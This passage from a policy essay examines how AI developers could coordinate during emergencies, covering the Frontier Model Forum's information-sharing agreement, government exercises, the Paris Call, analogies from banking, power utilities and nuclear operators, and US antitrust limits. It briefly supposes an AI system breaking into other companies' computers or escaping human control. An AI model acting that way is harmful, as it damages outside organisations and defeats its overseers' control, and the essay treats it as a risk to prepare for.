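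Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI developers disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous, and they don't know what their rivals would do in a crisis. They also have a reason to stay vague about when they would act, since publishing a trigger limits what managers can decide later.

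This argument explains a lack of joint restrictions better than a lack of warnings. A group that shares warnings can exclude companies that never contribute, but when a developer restricts a dangerous model, no one can exclude its rivals from the benefit. Developers also have some selfish interest in one another's safety, because a disaster at one would probably bring stricter rules for all. Mengesha doesn't measure the costs or the benefits, so it is unknown how large the shortfall is.

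Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses. An authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then spot gaps, such as two companies each expecting the other to warn hospitals. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it didn't act when its own conditions were met. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations could file detailed plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. The registry would then fill with what Clarke called fantasy documents, so the regular tabletop exercises in the proposal matter as much as the filings.

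### An agreement to share information

The main arrangement among AI developers is a voluntary agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits sharing to members and to three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards
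- threats, such as evidence about who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own

According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members may use shared information only for nine safety and security purposes, including improving safeguards, testing models, fixing weaknesses in their own systems and strengthening their incident response plans. A company could not, for example, use a warning about a rival's model in its advertising.

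The Frontier Model Forum claims that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies. Its *Progress Update* mentions collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and better safety procedures. Members have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. These claims are plausible, but the Forum hasn't published how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, or how often a recipient fixed something as a result. Its staff also have an interest in presenting the agreement as a success.

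The Forum's members have agreed only to share information, not to restrict a model, investigate a rival's incident or lend an engineer. The agreement also leaves out most of the companies that an AI system might attack. Hugging Face was not a member, so the agreement gave it no channel to OpenAI in July 2026. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced AI, though a victim is more likely to be a bank or a software host.

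Some cooperation goes beyond the Forum. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

### Government exercises and the Paris Call

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on a security incident involving AI. More than 50 people from agencies and companies spent four hours on it at a Microsoft office in Virginia. A second exercise, in San Francisco that September, used a financial services scenario. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook based on both exercises. It lists what a company should tell the agency about an AI security incident or flaw, and describes what the agency would do with the information.

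The playbook gives companies a useful contact and checklist before an emergency. But it is voluntary, and it mainly covers attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, so it offers less help with attacks carried out by a model. It also relies on the staff of CISA, which lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. There is little public evidence on whether companies that took part in the exercises now respond faster.

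The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, covers more kinds of emergency. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to have ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. It also supports rapid alerts about serious cyber incidents and incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. The signatories' only promise on further cooperation is to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

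*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government's text lists nine of each. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and Amazon is on neither list. So only half the Forum's members have joined the Paris Call. The other half can still receive warnings through the Forum, but neither the Forum nor the Paris Call includes a Chinese developer.

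OpenAI and more than 130 other companies have also called for a coordinated response to security threats from AI, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. This suggests they want to coordinate, but they would still have to decide who does what.

### What banks and electricity companies do

US banks set up an information-sharing centre in 1999, after the government asked important industries to exchange warnings about threats. In 2012 and 2013, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of dozens of US banks with traffic. Banks shared details of the attacks through the centre so that later targets could prepare. Security staff valued the sharing, but the banks also bought extra protection, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in their defences came from sharing.

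The banks' information-sharing arrangement works partly because they face the same criminals and gain little when customers lose faith in a competitor's security. Banks can also submit information anonymously, which makes it less embarrassing to admit a break-in. AI developers also face the same attackers as one another, but anonymity would be hard to preserve among six companies because a description of a faulty model might identify its maker.

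Information sharing can also decline over time. CISA runs a separate programme in which organisations automatically exchange technical signs of attacks. In 2024 an inspector general reported that participation had fallen from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The volume of shared information had fallen by 93%, largely because one major contributor had stopped sharing. An agreement among six AI companies could similarly lose most of its value if one of them left.

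Banks do more than share warnings. Joint exercises in the mid-2010s led to Sheltered Harbor, a scheme in which a bank saves customers' account data every night in a standard format. If an attack destroyed its systems, the bank or a partner could use the copy to give customers access to their money. AI developers' information-sharing agreement lacks this kind of practical arrangement.

Electricity companies lend one another repair crews after storms. When Hurricane Sandy cut power to more than eight million customers in 2012, about 67,000 workers helped restore it, by the industry's count, and military aircraft flew some crews and trucks from California. Companies give up very little by lending crews, because most serve separate areas and don't compete for customers, and the borrower pays for the crew. Power lines are similar enough that visiting workers can help immediately, and frequent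 storms keep the companies in practice.

A mutual aid agreement doesn't help if nobody invokes it. After Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, the island's bankrupt power company hired private contractors and waited about six weeks before formally asking the mainland companies for mutual aid. Some customers had no power for almost a year. Earlier help could have shortened the outage, but the damage was exceptional and the outage would still have been long.

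AI developers have few of these advantages. They compete for the same customers, their systems differ, and they rarely have a shared emergency to practise on. A closer model is the scheme that US electricity companies began in 2016 for lending each other cybersecurity experts. Members sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, so their lawyers don't have to negotiate one during an attack. The companies have used this scheme far less than they have used the storm crews, so its value is harder to judge.

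### The nuclear operators' peer body

US nuclear operators learned the danger of missing a warning from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and confused operators had cut off emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged it to send clearer instructions to operators, but it had not done so by the time a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

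Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to which every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs. Its inspectors, who include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but discusses them with the companies' chief executives, and the grades affect insurance costs. INPO also circulates lessons from incidents. In 1988 its criticism helped force out the leaders of Philadelphia Electric, after regulators found operators asleep at one of the company's plants.

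US reactors have become much more reliable since then. Their output rose from less than 60% of the maximum in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s, and serious incidents became rarer. INPO probably contributed, but the government also tightened its rules, and owners had strong financial reasons to keep plants running. Peer review also missed problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid.

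The sociologist Joseph Rees called nuclear plant operators "hostages of each other" in the title of his 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers are in a similar position. But nuclear operators mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a company that helped another lost no customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed INPO and could shut down a plant whose owner ignored INPO's advice.

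Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, reportedly modelled on FINRA, the body through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies are proceeding without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. That would be an important difference from FINRA, which a federal agency supervises and which brokers can't simply leave if they dislike its decisions. An AI developer could leave a purely voluntary body just when its rules became expensive.

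### Would cooperation be legal?

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. On 18 September 2026, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case rests largely on public statements. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers argue that slower progress would give them less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

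Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to begin safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests. Others want Congress to remove the doubt. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to pass a narrow exemption earlier in the year.

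Opponents suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". The Trump administration has called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. There is a precedent for their concern. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation.

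Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed government guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. Engineers had banned competitive bidding, saying it would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected this defence.

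The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts, and it asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Their answers therefore provide little evidence about a warning or a two-day restriction. Guidance such as a business review letter states the Justice Department's intentions, but it doesn't stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September case.

Companies have several other legal routes, which protect them to different degrees:

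| Existing route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Tells companies whether the Justice Department expects to sue | Does not stop private lawsuits |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Protects companies that share information about cyber threats, or help one another against them, from antitrust claims | Covers only cyber threats, and Congress let it lapse for a time in 2025 |
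| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Limits damages for joint research that companies have reported to the government | Does not cover a joint decision to restrict products |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Gives companies that follow a government-approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims | Needs a government sponsor and takes months to set up |

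During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Justice Department promised to answer urgent requests for review within seven days. The government also used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate, under an agreement that took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. Unless AI developers had completed one of these processes beforehand, both would be far too slow for an AI system that was already breaking into other companies' computers.

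The legal risk is lowest for sharing warnings and tracing an attack. It is highest for jointly restricting models, which is also where companies have the weakest incentive to cooperate. Companies could share the evidence but decide separately how to respond, which the subscribers' own argument allows. One company might still not act, and only a government order could reliably solve that problem. None of this requires a broad exemption for slowing development, so the dispute over slowdowns shouldn't delay an agreement on emergencies.

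### What to settle in advance

Contacts are the easiest thing to arrange. Each developer could give the others a phone number that someone with authority answers day and night, and test it regularly. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* points out that data centre operators and AI safety experts also need to know the government's emergency staff before a crisis, because many of them have never dealt with one another. The contact list should also include hosting companies such as Hugging Face.

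Warnings should require less evidence than restrictions. As with pausing a test, a small chance that the problem is real is enough to justify a warning, because recipients can check it with little effort. But staff may stop reading warnings if they get too many. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director calls for information channels that favour "signal rather than volume". Severity levels would help if every company used the same ones. For restrictions, a company could state in advance what evidence would persuade it to act even if its rivals didn't.

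Lawyers can also do most of their work before an emergency. They can sign confidentiality terms, decide which logs a company may hand over, and list what staff must never discuss, such as prices and release dates. Meserole has asked the government to clarify what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are updating their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies could include an example about AI emergencies. Any plan for joint restrictions would need more legal protection, probably a government-approved agreement with a short time limit and a written record of every meeting.

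Joint exercises would show whether these arrangements work. One company could send the others a harmless test weakness at an unannounced time, then measure how long each takes to acknowledge it, reproduce it and say whether its own model is affected. In a harder exercise, executives would decide whether to restrict a popular model without knowing what their rivals will do. The companies' lawyers should take part, because they may cause much of the delay in a real emergency. Some companies outside the Forum should also take part, because the victim of an attack may be the first to notice it.
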